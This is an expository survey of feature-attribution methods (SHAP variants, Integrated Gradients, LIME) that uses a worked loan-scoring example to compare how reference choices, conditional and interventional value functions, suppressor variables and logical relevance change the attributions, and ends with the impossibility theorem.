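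The uniqueness proof assumes an agreed definition of *v*(*S*), the prediction when only the features in *S* are present. Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so someone has to choose how to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the expected prediction given the known feature values, but suggest approximating it by treating the features as independent. When features are correlated, the definition and the approximation can give different attributions.

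### KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is in general #P-hard, a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard ones. *Verified SHAP* and other recent work therefore look for special cases and approximations.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values for any model by turning the problem into a regression:

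1. Choose a set of coalitions.
2. For each one, build an input that has the instance's values for the features in the coalition and the reference's values for the rest, and record the model's prediction. If the reference is a set of cases, average over them.
3. Give each coalition of *s* features the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
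4. Find the formula g(z) that best fits the recorded predictions under those weights. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, because the formula divides by zero there. In practice, this means requiring g(z) to match the model exactly for the reference and the instance, which guarantees completeness. Among the other coalitions, very small and very large ones get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

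For Ana, the six coalitions in between all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is

risk ≈ 10 + 10 × (low income) + 20 × (high debt) + 30 × (missed payment).

The coefficients are exactly her Shapley values. But the formula's result is 10 points too high for four of the eight profiles, including an applicant whose only problem is high debt. KernelSHAP uses the formula to calculate attributions, and a lender who used it to score other applicants would make mistakes.

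Going through all the coalitions takes on the order of 2ⁿ + n³ steps, so KernelSHAP samples the coalitions when there are more than a few features. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, and that they are exact with a small sample if the features do not interact. With a limited sample, though, the estimates can be biased, meaning that their average over many runs can differ from the true value. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), attempts to remove this bias have generally made the estimates vary much more from run to run.

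*Adalina* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of model queries that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs. The limit grows with n log n and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the limit. Other researchers replace the straight-line fit with a more flexible one. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes one such method, PolySHAP, which includes interactions in the regression. PolySHAP is more accurate, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of terms.

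### TreeSHAP

The structure of some models makes it fast to calculate Shapley values exactly. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an instance and gives a prediction at the leaf, where the branch ends. Many widely used models for tabular data, such as XGBoost, add up the outputs of large numbers of trees. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed for these models, computes their Shapley values without sampling coalitions.

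The slow version of the algorithm finds the value of a coalition by going down the tree from the top. Where the tree tests a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the instance. Where it tests any other feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. Suppose the lender had written the loan model as a tree, and past applicants had split equally at every test. The average would be 35 with nothing known about the applicant, 45 if she were known to have high debt, 50 if she were known to have missed a payment, and 65 if both were known. The Shapley formula then gives Ana 5, 12.5 and 17.5, the same values as comparing her with all eight profiles, weighted equally.

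The slow version goes down the tree once for every coalition, whereas the fast version goes down once for all of them, tracking what share of the coalitions would reach each point. It records these shares separately for each coalition size because the Shapley formula weights each size differently. At each leaf, it uses the shares to calculate how much that leaf's prediction contributes to the Shapley value of each feature on the path. It then adds the results across all leaves and trees, which additivity permits.

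For T trees with at most L leaves, maximum depth D, and n features, this reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2ⁿ to T × L × D². With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from more than 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree model of that size in 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP is still slow on much deeper trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed it on five text-classification models with trees up to 100 levels deep, and it took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per instance. A later algorithm, Linear TreeSHAP, took 7 to 87 milliseconds, but *WOODELF-HD* (2026) warns that it is numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* uses completeness to test for numerical errors, since exact Shapley values must add up to the right total.

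TreeSHAP can also compare an instance with a chosen set of reference cases instead of using the shares of training data in the tree. In the standard software package, part of the computation for this grows with the number of instances multiplied by the number of reference cases. *WOODELF-HD* discusses newer algorithms whose computation grows with the sum of the two numbers. TreeSHAP's speed has made it attractive even for models that are not trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) explains that people sometimes train a set of trees to imitate another model and then apply TreeSHAP to the trees. The resulting numbers are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the trees imitate it.

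Lundberg and colleagues also propose SHAP interaction values, which report an interaction without dividing it among single features. These values form a table with a main effect for each feature and an entry for each pair. Compared with the applicant who has none of the three features, Ana has main effects of 10, 10 and 20, and an interaction of 20 between debt and the missed payment. These are the terms of the loan formula itself, and Ana can see from them that the two problems made each other worse, which she could not see from 10, 20 and 30. The drawback is length, since thirty features have 435 pairs.

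### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a prediction changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It suits neural networks, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features at once. Ana's features are yes or no, so using gradients means extending the loan formula to values in between, such as 0.5 for moderately high debt. The gradients are then

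- low income: 10
- high debt: 10 + 20 × (missed payment)
- missed payment: 20 + 20 × (high debt)

At Ana's values they are 10, 30 and 40. These are the same numbers that removal gave, because the formula changes at a constant rate as any one feature goes from 0 to 1. They also have the same fault of adding up to 80.

Gradients can give worse attributions in models with curves or flat stretches. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for the rise, which it alone caused. The lender's decision has the same problem. A small change in Ana's debt, or in any other feature, wouldn't change the refusal, so the gradient of the decision is zero for every feature.

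### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by adding up the gradients along the whole way from the reference to the instance. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves all the features together in a straight line. The attribution for feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the instance. On the way from the all-no applicant to Ana, all three features equal α. The gradient for income is always 10, the gradient for debt is 10 + 20α, and the gradient for the missed payment is 20 + 20α. Since the average of α along the way is 1/2, the attributions are 10, 20 and 30.

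Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up all the small changes along a route gives the total change. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the route. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is not close enough. With 20 steps, their formula gives Ana 10, 20.5 and 30.5, which add up to 61 instead of 60.

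A straight line is one of many possible routes. The total is the same for all of them, but its division among the features depends on the route. Raising Ana's debt fully before changing her missed payment gives debt 10 and the missed payment 40. Reversing the order gives debt 30 and the missed payment 20. These are the contributions from the different orders of arrival, so the Shapley value is the average over all routes that change one feature at a time. Integrated Gradients uses only the straight line, and it is the only single-route method that always treats interchangeable features equally. Economists already knew this rule as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing.

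The two methods agree in Ana's case, but not in every case. Take a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an instance of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the second number is always three times the first, so Integrated Gradients gives the first all the credit. The Shapley value gives each number 1/2, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

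Integrated Gradients also depends on predictions for cases that may never occur. Replacing the missed payment with its square in the last term of the loan formula leaves all eight scores unchanged, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. The Shapley values remain 10, 20 and 30, but Integrated Gradients now gives about 10, 16.7 and 33.3, because squaring changes the formula's values between 0 and 1. This is a reason to prefer the Shapley value when features can only be yes or no. Integrated Gradients is more practical for an image with 10,000 pixels, because calculating Shapley values takes 10,000 calls to the network for even one order of arrival.

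Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, which requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without this property, attributions may reflect a network's architecture as well as the importance of its inputs. But the property also means that attributions cannot show how a lender computes a score. A lender who calculates Ana's score from the formula would get the same attributions as one who looks it up in a table of eight rows.

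### LIME

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and the simple model that it fits near an instance is usually a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the instance in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. The method then works as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of the instance by removing random words or patches.
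2. Get the model's prediction for each version.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose up to *K* words or patches, and fit a weighted linear formula to the predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The limit *K* keeps the explanation short. With *K* set to 2, Ana's explanation would leave out her income.

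In Ana's case, the width affects two of the three coefficients. Suppose that LIME uses each of the eight profiles once, and that each feature removed from Ana's record multiplies a profile's weight by *w*. If *w* is 1, distance doesn't matter, and if it is near 0, only Ana's closest neighbours count. Let *p* be the weighted share of profiles that still have a given feature, which is 1/(1 + *w*). High debt adds 30 points in the profiles with a missed payment and 10 in the others, so its coefficient is the weighted average, 10 + 20*p*. By the same reasoning, the coefficient for the missed payment is 20 + 20*p*, while income's is always 10.

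With equal weights, *p* is 1/2 and the coefficients are 10, 20 and 30. Together with a starting value of 5, these give the simplified loan formula from the discussion of idealisations. If *w* is 1/4, the coefficients are 10, 26 and 36. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 10, 30 and 40, the same values that removal gives. None of these results is an error. Coefficients from a narrow neighbourhood describe the effect of small departures from Ana's present situation, while those from a wide one describe the model's average behaviour over more of the profiles. But a user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell which of these they describe.

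KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear formula but differ mainly in their weights. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as heuristic and show that using them generally violates local accuracy, consistency or both. With equal weights, for instance, LIME's formula gives Ana a score of 65 instead of 70. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may be unfaithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, and suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user. Fitting the explanation to samples also introduces uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook it.

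Rough numbers may be good enough for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. An exact share for "Posting" isn't needed to see that the classifier has learned something useless. LIME's speed is also acceptable for this purpose. Explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from an image network took about 10 minutes.

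### Changing the reference

So far the reference has mostly been an applicant with none of Ana's problems. Suppose Ana instead compares herself with an applicant who has high debt but neither of the other two features, and who scores 20. The Shapley values now divide 50 points into 10, 0 and 40. Debt gets nothing because both applicants have it, and the missed payment gets all 20 shared points because the reference applicant already has high debt. Debt's value has fallen from 20 to 0, although the model and Ana's record are the same as before.

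These attributions are contrastive because they explain why the model made this prediction rather than the one it makes for the reference. A feature can therefore get zero even if the model uses it. This also happens with images. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference for object recognition, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the instance and the reference, so every black pixel gets zero, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts.

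### The choices behind every attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that these assumptions come down to five choices. Different methods depend on different choices.

- The value function determines what it means for a feature to be absent, and SHAP depends on it.
- The reference determines what the instance is compared with.
- The path is the route from the reference to the instance, which Integrated Gradients takes to be a straight line.
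- The perturbation distribution determines which altered versions of the instance count, and by how much, as LIME's width does.
- The conservation rule matters for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which start with a network's output and pass it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step while keeping the total the same.

Ana's attributions under several of these choices are as follows.

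| Method and comparison | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Adding one feature at a time to the all-no applicant | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Shapley value, all-no applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Shapley value, average of all eight profiles | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Shapley value, applicant with high debt only | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
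| Integrated Gradients, all-no applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| LIME, *w* = 1/4 | 10 | 26 | 36 | 72 |

Every row is a correct calculation from the same formula. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of ten things that researchers should report along with an attribution. It covers the five choices, as well as which output the attribution explains, what counts as a feature, and how large the approximation error is. The choice of output matters for Ana as much as the reference does. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, her Shapley values relative to the all-no applicant are 0 for income and 1/2 each for debt and the missed payment. A lender who tells her that income "contributed 10" therefore also has to tell her which output it contributed to and whom she was compared with.

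## What it means for a feature to be absent, and for it to matter

Scoring a coalition requires values for the features it leaves out. In most of the examples so far, those values came from the all-no applicant. When the reference is a whole population, there are two common ways to choose them, which can give different scores if the features are correlated.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The interventional choice takes the missing values from applicants drawn at random, whatever the known values are. The conditional choice takes them only from applicants who share the known values. If *S* is the set of known features, x_S is Ana's values for them and X is a random applicant, the score for *S* is

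- interventional: the average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all applicants
- conditional: the average of f(X) over the applicants for whom X_S = x_S

Some authors write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have both high debt and a missed payment, and the other half have neither. Half of all applicants have a low income, which is unrelated to the other two features. The average score is then 40, which leaves 30 of Ana's 70 points to explain.

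| Known about Ana | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40 | 40 |
| high debt | 45 | 65 |
| missed payment | 50 | 65 |
| high debt and missed payment | 65 | 65 |

Knowing her income as well adds 5 to every row. The two columns differ because they fill in the blanks differently. If only her debt is known, the interventional choice gives her a missed payment half the time, so the result is 45, the average of 25 and 65. The conditional choice always gives her a missed payment, because everyone with high debt has one.

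Averaging over the orders of arrival, as before, gives Shapley values of 5 for income, 10 for debt and 15 for the missed payment under the interventional choice. The conditional values are 5, 12.5 and 12.5, because whichever of debt and the missed payment comes first reveals the other and so gets all 25 points.

### Applicants who do not exist, features the model does not use

The score of 25 in that calculation belongs to applicants with high debt and no missed payment, and the lender has none. Nothing in the data shows whether the formula is right about them. Another lender might use

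risk = 10 + 10 × (low income) + 50 × (missed payment),

which gives every actual applicant the same score as the original formula. Ana's interventional values would now be 5, 0 and 25. The change from 10 to 0 for debt comes entirely from applicants who have never applied.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, regard this as a serious fault because a model has learned little about cases unlike its training data. It also allows cheating. Slack and colleagues, whom they cite, built models that discriminate illegally among realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

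The conditional choice avoids unreal applicants, but it can credit a feature that the model does not use. Take a lender whose formula is

risk = 10 + 40 × (missed payment).

Ana scores 50 and the average is 30. The interventional values are 0 for debt and 20 for the missed payment. The conditional values are 10 for each, even though debt isn't in the formula.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, because debt does add something here. Learning that Ana has high debt reveals that she has missed a payment, which raises her expected score from 30 to 50. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Shapley's axioms apply to the coalition scores and not to the model itself, so the uniqueness proof cannot determine which Shapley values to use.

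They found the same effect in a linear model of how diabetes progresses, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values for the other seven were not zero. An auditor who had required a lender to leave out a feature could wrongly conclude from such numbers that the lender had kept it.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. With *d* features there are 2^*d* coalitions, and many may have very few matching cases. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, the only match for every nonempty coalition is that patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, whichever it is, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend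 on how close a match must be to count.

Kumar and colleagues add that conditional values depend on which features the explainer lists. In the last example, the missed payment gets 20 if it is listed alone and 10 if debt is listed too. Adding the debt collector's letter from the earlier example, which goes to exactly the same applicants, reduces each share to 6.7. Two auditors could examine the same formula and report different numbers for the same feature because one included a duplicate.

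### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional choice with an argument about causes. They distinguish a feature of a person from the corresponding input to the algorithm. Ana's debt may have many causes and effects in her life, but the only effect of the number in the debt field that matters here is its effect on the output. One can find that effect by changing the number and leaving the other fields alone, without knowing why debt and missed payments go together. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, which ignores correlation, was already the right quantity, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately made it worse.

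Kumar and colleagues call the decision between these two options a catch-22. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think each choice is right for some purposes. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. In the order of each ranking, they set up to ten features to the population average, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. For a linear model, though, this result is close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output when that feature moves to the average. The experiment illustrates what interventional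 values mean, but it is not independent evidence that they are better.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional values gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who cares more about the genes than about the model. But they also found that a linear model that keeps correlated genes together spreads the credit itself, which makes the conditional calculation less necessary.

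They also suggest using the conditional choice to detect proxies. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. A lender's model might similarly depend on race through postcodes. A conditional value can suggest such a dependence, but as Chen and colleagues note, so can checking which features correlate with the excluded one.

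The interventional choice is better for Ana's question about the lender's formula, provided she also learns when it relied on applicants who don't exist. The conditional choice answers a question about what her features reveal. Ana can't tell from the label "SHAP" which one she has been given. According to Janzing and colleagues, the tree explainer in the standard software had switched to the interventional choice by 2019, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

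One attempt at a compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies each prediction by how common the case is, so that impossible applicants contribute nothing. The method guarantees a zero attribution only for a feature that affects neither the model nor how common a case is. The attributions also add up to a difference between predictions weighted by frequency, rather than between the predictions themselves, which would be hard to explain to Ana.

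### Bringing in causes

A third approach uses knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the average prediction that would result if someone actively set the known features, including any effects on the other features. Suppose high debt causes people to miss payments, and the formula is again the one that uses only the missed payment. Giving someone high debt would then also give them a missed payment, and the causal values are 10 for debt and 10 for the missed payment. If losing a job causes both problems instead, giving someone high debt would not change their payment record, and the values are 0 for debt and 20 for the missed payment.

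Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues that keeps the conditional averages but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Method, for risk = 10 + 40 × (missed payment) | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 20 |
| Conditional | 10 | 10 |
| Causal, if debt causes missed payments | 10 | 10 |
| Causal, if job loss causes both | 0 | 20 |
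| Causes first, if debt causes missed payments | 20 | 0 |

The last row assigns the entire attribution to the feature that the formula doesn't contain. That is defensible if the aim is to trace a high score to its origin in a person's life, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the lender looks at. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on prior causal knowledge, which people often lack. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

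### A feature can matter to the model and not to the target

The target is what a model is trained to predict, such as whether a borrower will default. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most attribution methods cannot support the conclusions people draw about the target. They want methods to have the "statistical association property", meaning that a feature gets a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target.

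Their simplest counterexample has a target Y and two features: X₂, which is independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. A model that adds the features is always right, because (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y. Neither feature can do this alone. X₂ is useful only for cancelling the irrelevant part of X₁. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in medicine. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. For example, let Y be 1 for ill and −1 for healthy, with half of each sex ill, and code sex as 1 or −1. The marker is Y minus the sex code. A patient with a reading of 0 is then ill if their sex code is 1 and healthy if it is −1, so a good model has to use both the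 marker and sex.

For an ill patient with a reading of 0, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for the marker and 1 for sex, since the reading is exactly average. The conditional values are 1/2 each. A doctor who saw either explanation might wrongly conclude that the patient's sex puts them at risk.

The argument of Haufe and colleagues has four premises:

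1. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to choose what to change in the world.
2. All of these uses require the statistical association property.
3. The most accurate model may have to use a feature that has no association with the target.
4. Popular attribution methods give such a feature a non-zero attribution.

They conclude that popular methods cannot reliably serve these purposes. The third and fourth premises are mathematical. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible classifier for two features with correlated noise, where only one feature is associated with the target. The classifier gives the other feature, the suppressor, a non-zero weight whenever the correlation is not zero. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients,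 LIME, both versions of SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. They add that using a readable model does not avoid the problem, since the model in their example is a sum of two numbers.

The second premise is more doubtful, because an attribution may describe the model without describing the world. The distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between a person's features and a model's inputs supports this reply. If a clerk enters the wrong sex for a patient with a reading of 0, the model will give the wrong diagnosis. A hospital considering whether to stop recording patients' sex needs to know this, and an attribution of zero would hide it. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention developers who want to find every feature a model uses so that they can remove the rest, and the property would hinder that work.

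The property as defined is also too strict, because it considers each feature separately. Suppose borrowers default if they have exactly one of two characteristics, and half of borrowers have each characteristic, independently of the other. Neither characteristic is associated with default by itself, since half of the people with it default and so do half of the people without it. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give both characteristics zero, even though together they completely determine the outcome.

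But this reply means that an attribution to sex is no evidence that sex is related to the disease, though many readers would take it that way. The attribution also doesn't show that the model treats the sexes differently in any objectionable way. Among actual patients, the model's output does not vary with sex, because the model uses the sex code to remove the effect of sex on the marker. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model might use a protected characteristic to cancel its influence on another feature. An auditor who sees the attribution still has to find out whether the model is doing this or treating the groups differently in an objectionable way.

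Some methods avoid crediting suppressors. One is the Pattern method, from earlier work by Haufe and others, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the medical example, the marker scores 1 and sex scores 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single predictions of more complicated models by applying it to a local linear approximation such as LIME's. It uses the model's output because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model. But the Pattern method has the same weakness as conditional Shapley values. For the lender who uses only missed payments, it would give debt as much credit as missed payments, because both rise and fall with the score in exactly the same way.

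A feature can be associated with the target without causing it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. The behaviour helps to predict the condition, but changing the behaviour would not cure it. Similarly, removing a missed payment from a borrower's record lowers the score but may not prevent a default.

### Logical relevance

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have a different objection, which would apply even if all features were independent. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, they look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if, with its features fixed at the instance's values, changing the other features cannot change the prediction. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. For Ana's refusal,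 the only minimal set is high debt and the missed payment, so her income is irrelevant.

Shapley values don't always reflect this distinction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features. The model returns 1 whenever feature A is yes. If A is no, it returns 1.5 when feature B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. For an instance with yes for both, A guarantees the output of 1, so B is irrelevant. Yet if all four combinations of A and B are equally common, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25.

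The zero comes from two effects that cancel. The average output is 0.75, so learning A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. If we learn B first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it by 0.25. The features in this example are independent, so the interventional and conditional choices both give zero.

Such conflicts are common. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes/no function of four yes/no features. In more than 99 per cent of these functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one instance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes/no features.

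Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its successes in science and business and to the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They rightly reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour. A better defence is that Shapley values can include influences that logical relevance leaves out. Suppose the original lender accepts an applicant with high debt and no missed payment. The clean payment record guarantees the acceptance, so the debt is irrelevant. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and all eight profiles are equally common, the Shapley values are 1/8 for the debt and −3/8 for the payment record. The debt counted somewhat against the applicant, and the payment record more than made up for it. Many people would find that a reasonable account. A non-zero value for an irrelevant feature is a mistake only if the reader takes it to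 mean that the feature could have changed this decision.

The example with A and B is harder to defend. A reader who sees 0 for A will naturally think that A made no difference, even though changing A is the only way to change the output. So a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, and a non-zero value doesn't show that changing the feature alone would change the prediction.

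*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes these problems entirely to the coalition scores and keeps Shapley's formula. In the corrected version, a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A then gets 1 and B gets 0, and Ana's refusal gives 0 for income and 1/2 each for debt and the missed payment. For numerical predictions, someone also has to decide how large a change counts. Ana's score is 70. If any change to it counts, all three features are needed to guarantee it and each gets 1/3, although removing the missed payment lowers her score four times as much as removing the low income. If changes of up to 10 points don't count, income drops to 0. The corrected version is therefore better suited to explaining a decision than to dividing up a numerical score.

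The corrected scores also take a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features will be hard to compute in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only against a sample of cases, such as the training data, which brings back the problem of correlated features. If every applicant in the sample has either both high debt and missed payments or neither, high debt by itself "guarantees" a refusal from the lender who looks only at missed payments, and the corrected scores give high debt 1/2.

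## What a reader can infer from an attribution

A positive Shapley value, even an exactly correct one, doesn't imply that the score would be lower without the feature. Relative to the applicant with none of the three features, Ana's missed payment has a Shapley value of 30, more than her debt or her income. She will probably conclude that she would have scored lower without it. That is true at the original lender, where her score would fall from 70 to 30.

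Suppose another lender uses the same table of scores with two changes. An applicant with low income and high debt but no missed payment scores 75 instead of 30, and so does an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment. Ana's Shapley values are still 10, 20 and 30. The missed payment adds 45 points more than before in the two orders where it comes first and 45 points less in the two where it comes last, so the changes cancel. They also cancel for debt and income. Yet at this lender, removing the missed payment from Ana's record would raise her score from 70 to 75.

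Researchers make Ana's inference in published work. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), which scores job advertisements for the risk of labour exploitation, takes the sign of a SHAP value to show whether a feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk. This is correct for logistic regression, one of its three candidate models, because the model computes a weighted sum before converting it to a probability. A feature that is present therefore gets a positive SHAP value exactly when its weight is positive. The other two candidates, random forests and XGBoost, can contain interactions, so the sign may not show whether the feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk.

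Comparing SHAP values across many patients tells a reader more than a single value does, but it doesn't always show how a prediction would change if one feature changed. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Most other patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while the value for a 53-year-old is zero. The doctor will naturally conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53, which is safe only if the model is additive, because each SHAP value then depends on its own feature alone. The paper also shows a case in which the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but the prediction for one of those patients falls as that patient's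 age increases and everything else stays fixed. This can happen because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of the other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the values for age doesn't show.

### Two lenders with the same attribution

Even for an additive model, a single attribution doesn't show which way the score would move if the feature's value changed. Suppose two lenders, North and South, record debt as an amount instead of a yes or no, and add the following points to an applicant's risk.

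| Debt (thousands) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by North | 0 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Points added by South | 0 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

A model could learn South's odd-looking curve if most people with large debts had already passed another bank's checks. Ana owes 5,000, and her debt gets an attribution of 20 at each lender when she is compared with an applicant who has no debt. If she borrowed another 1,000, her score would rise by 4 points at North and fall by 5 at South.

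This can also happen when the reference is a whole population. The two curves must then also have the same average over all applicants, and South can match that average by adding more or fewer points for debts far from Ana's.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give it for its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, the properties leave a method no choice about an additive model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), because feature *i* must get

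aᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (the average of fᵢ over the reference cases).

This formula uses the function's value at the instance and its average over the reference cases, but not its slope at the instance, so North and South get the same number.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model, such as "more debt would lower Ana's score" and "more debt would raise it". A test is any rule that takes the attribution and picks one of them, possibly at random. Its specificity is the probability of correctly picking "lower", for whichever model of that kind the test handles worst. Its sensitivity is the same worst-case probability for "raise". Someone who ignores the attribution and says "raise" with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete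 and linear attribution can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

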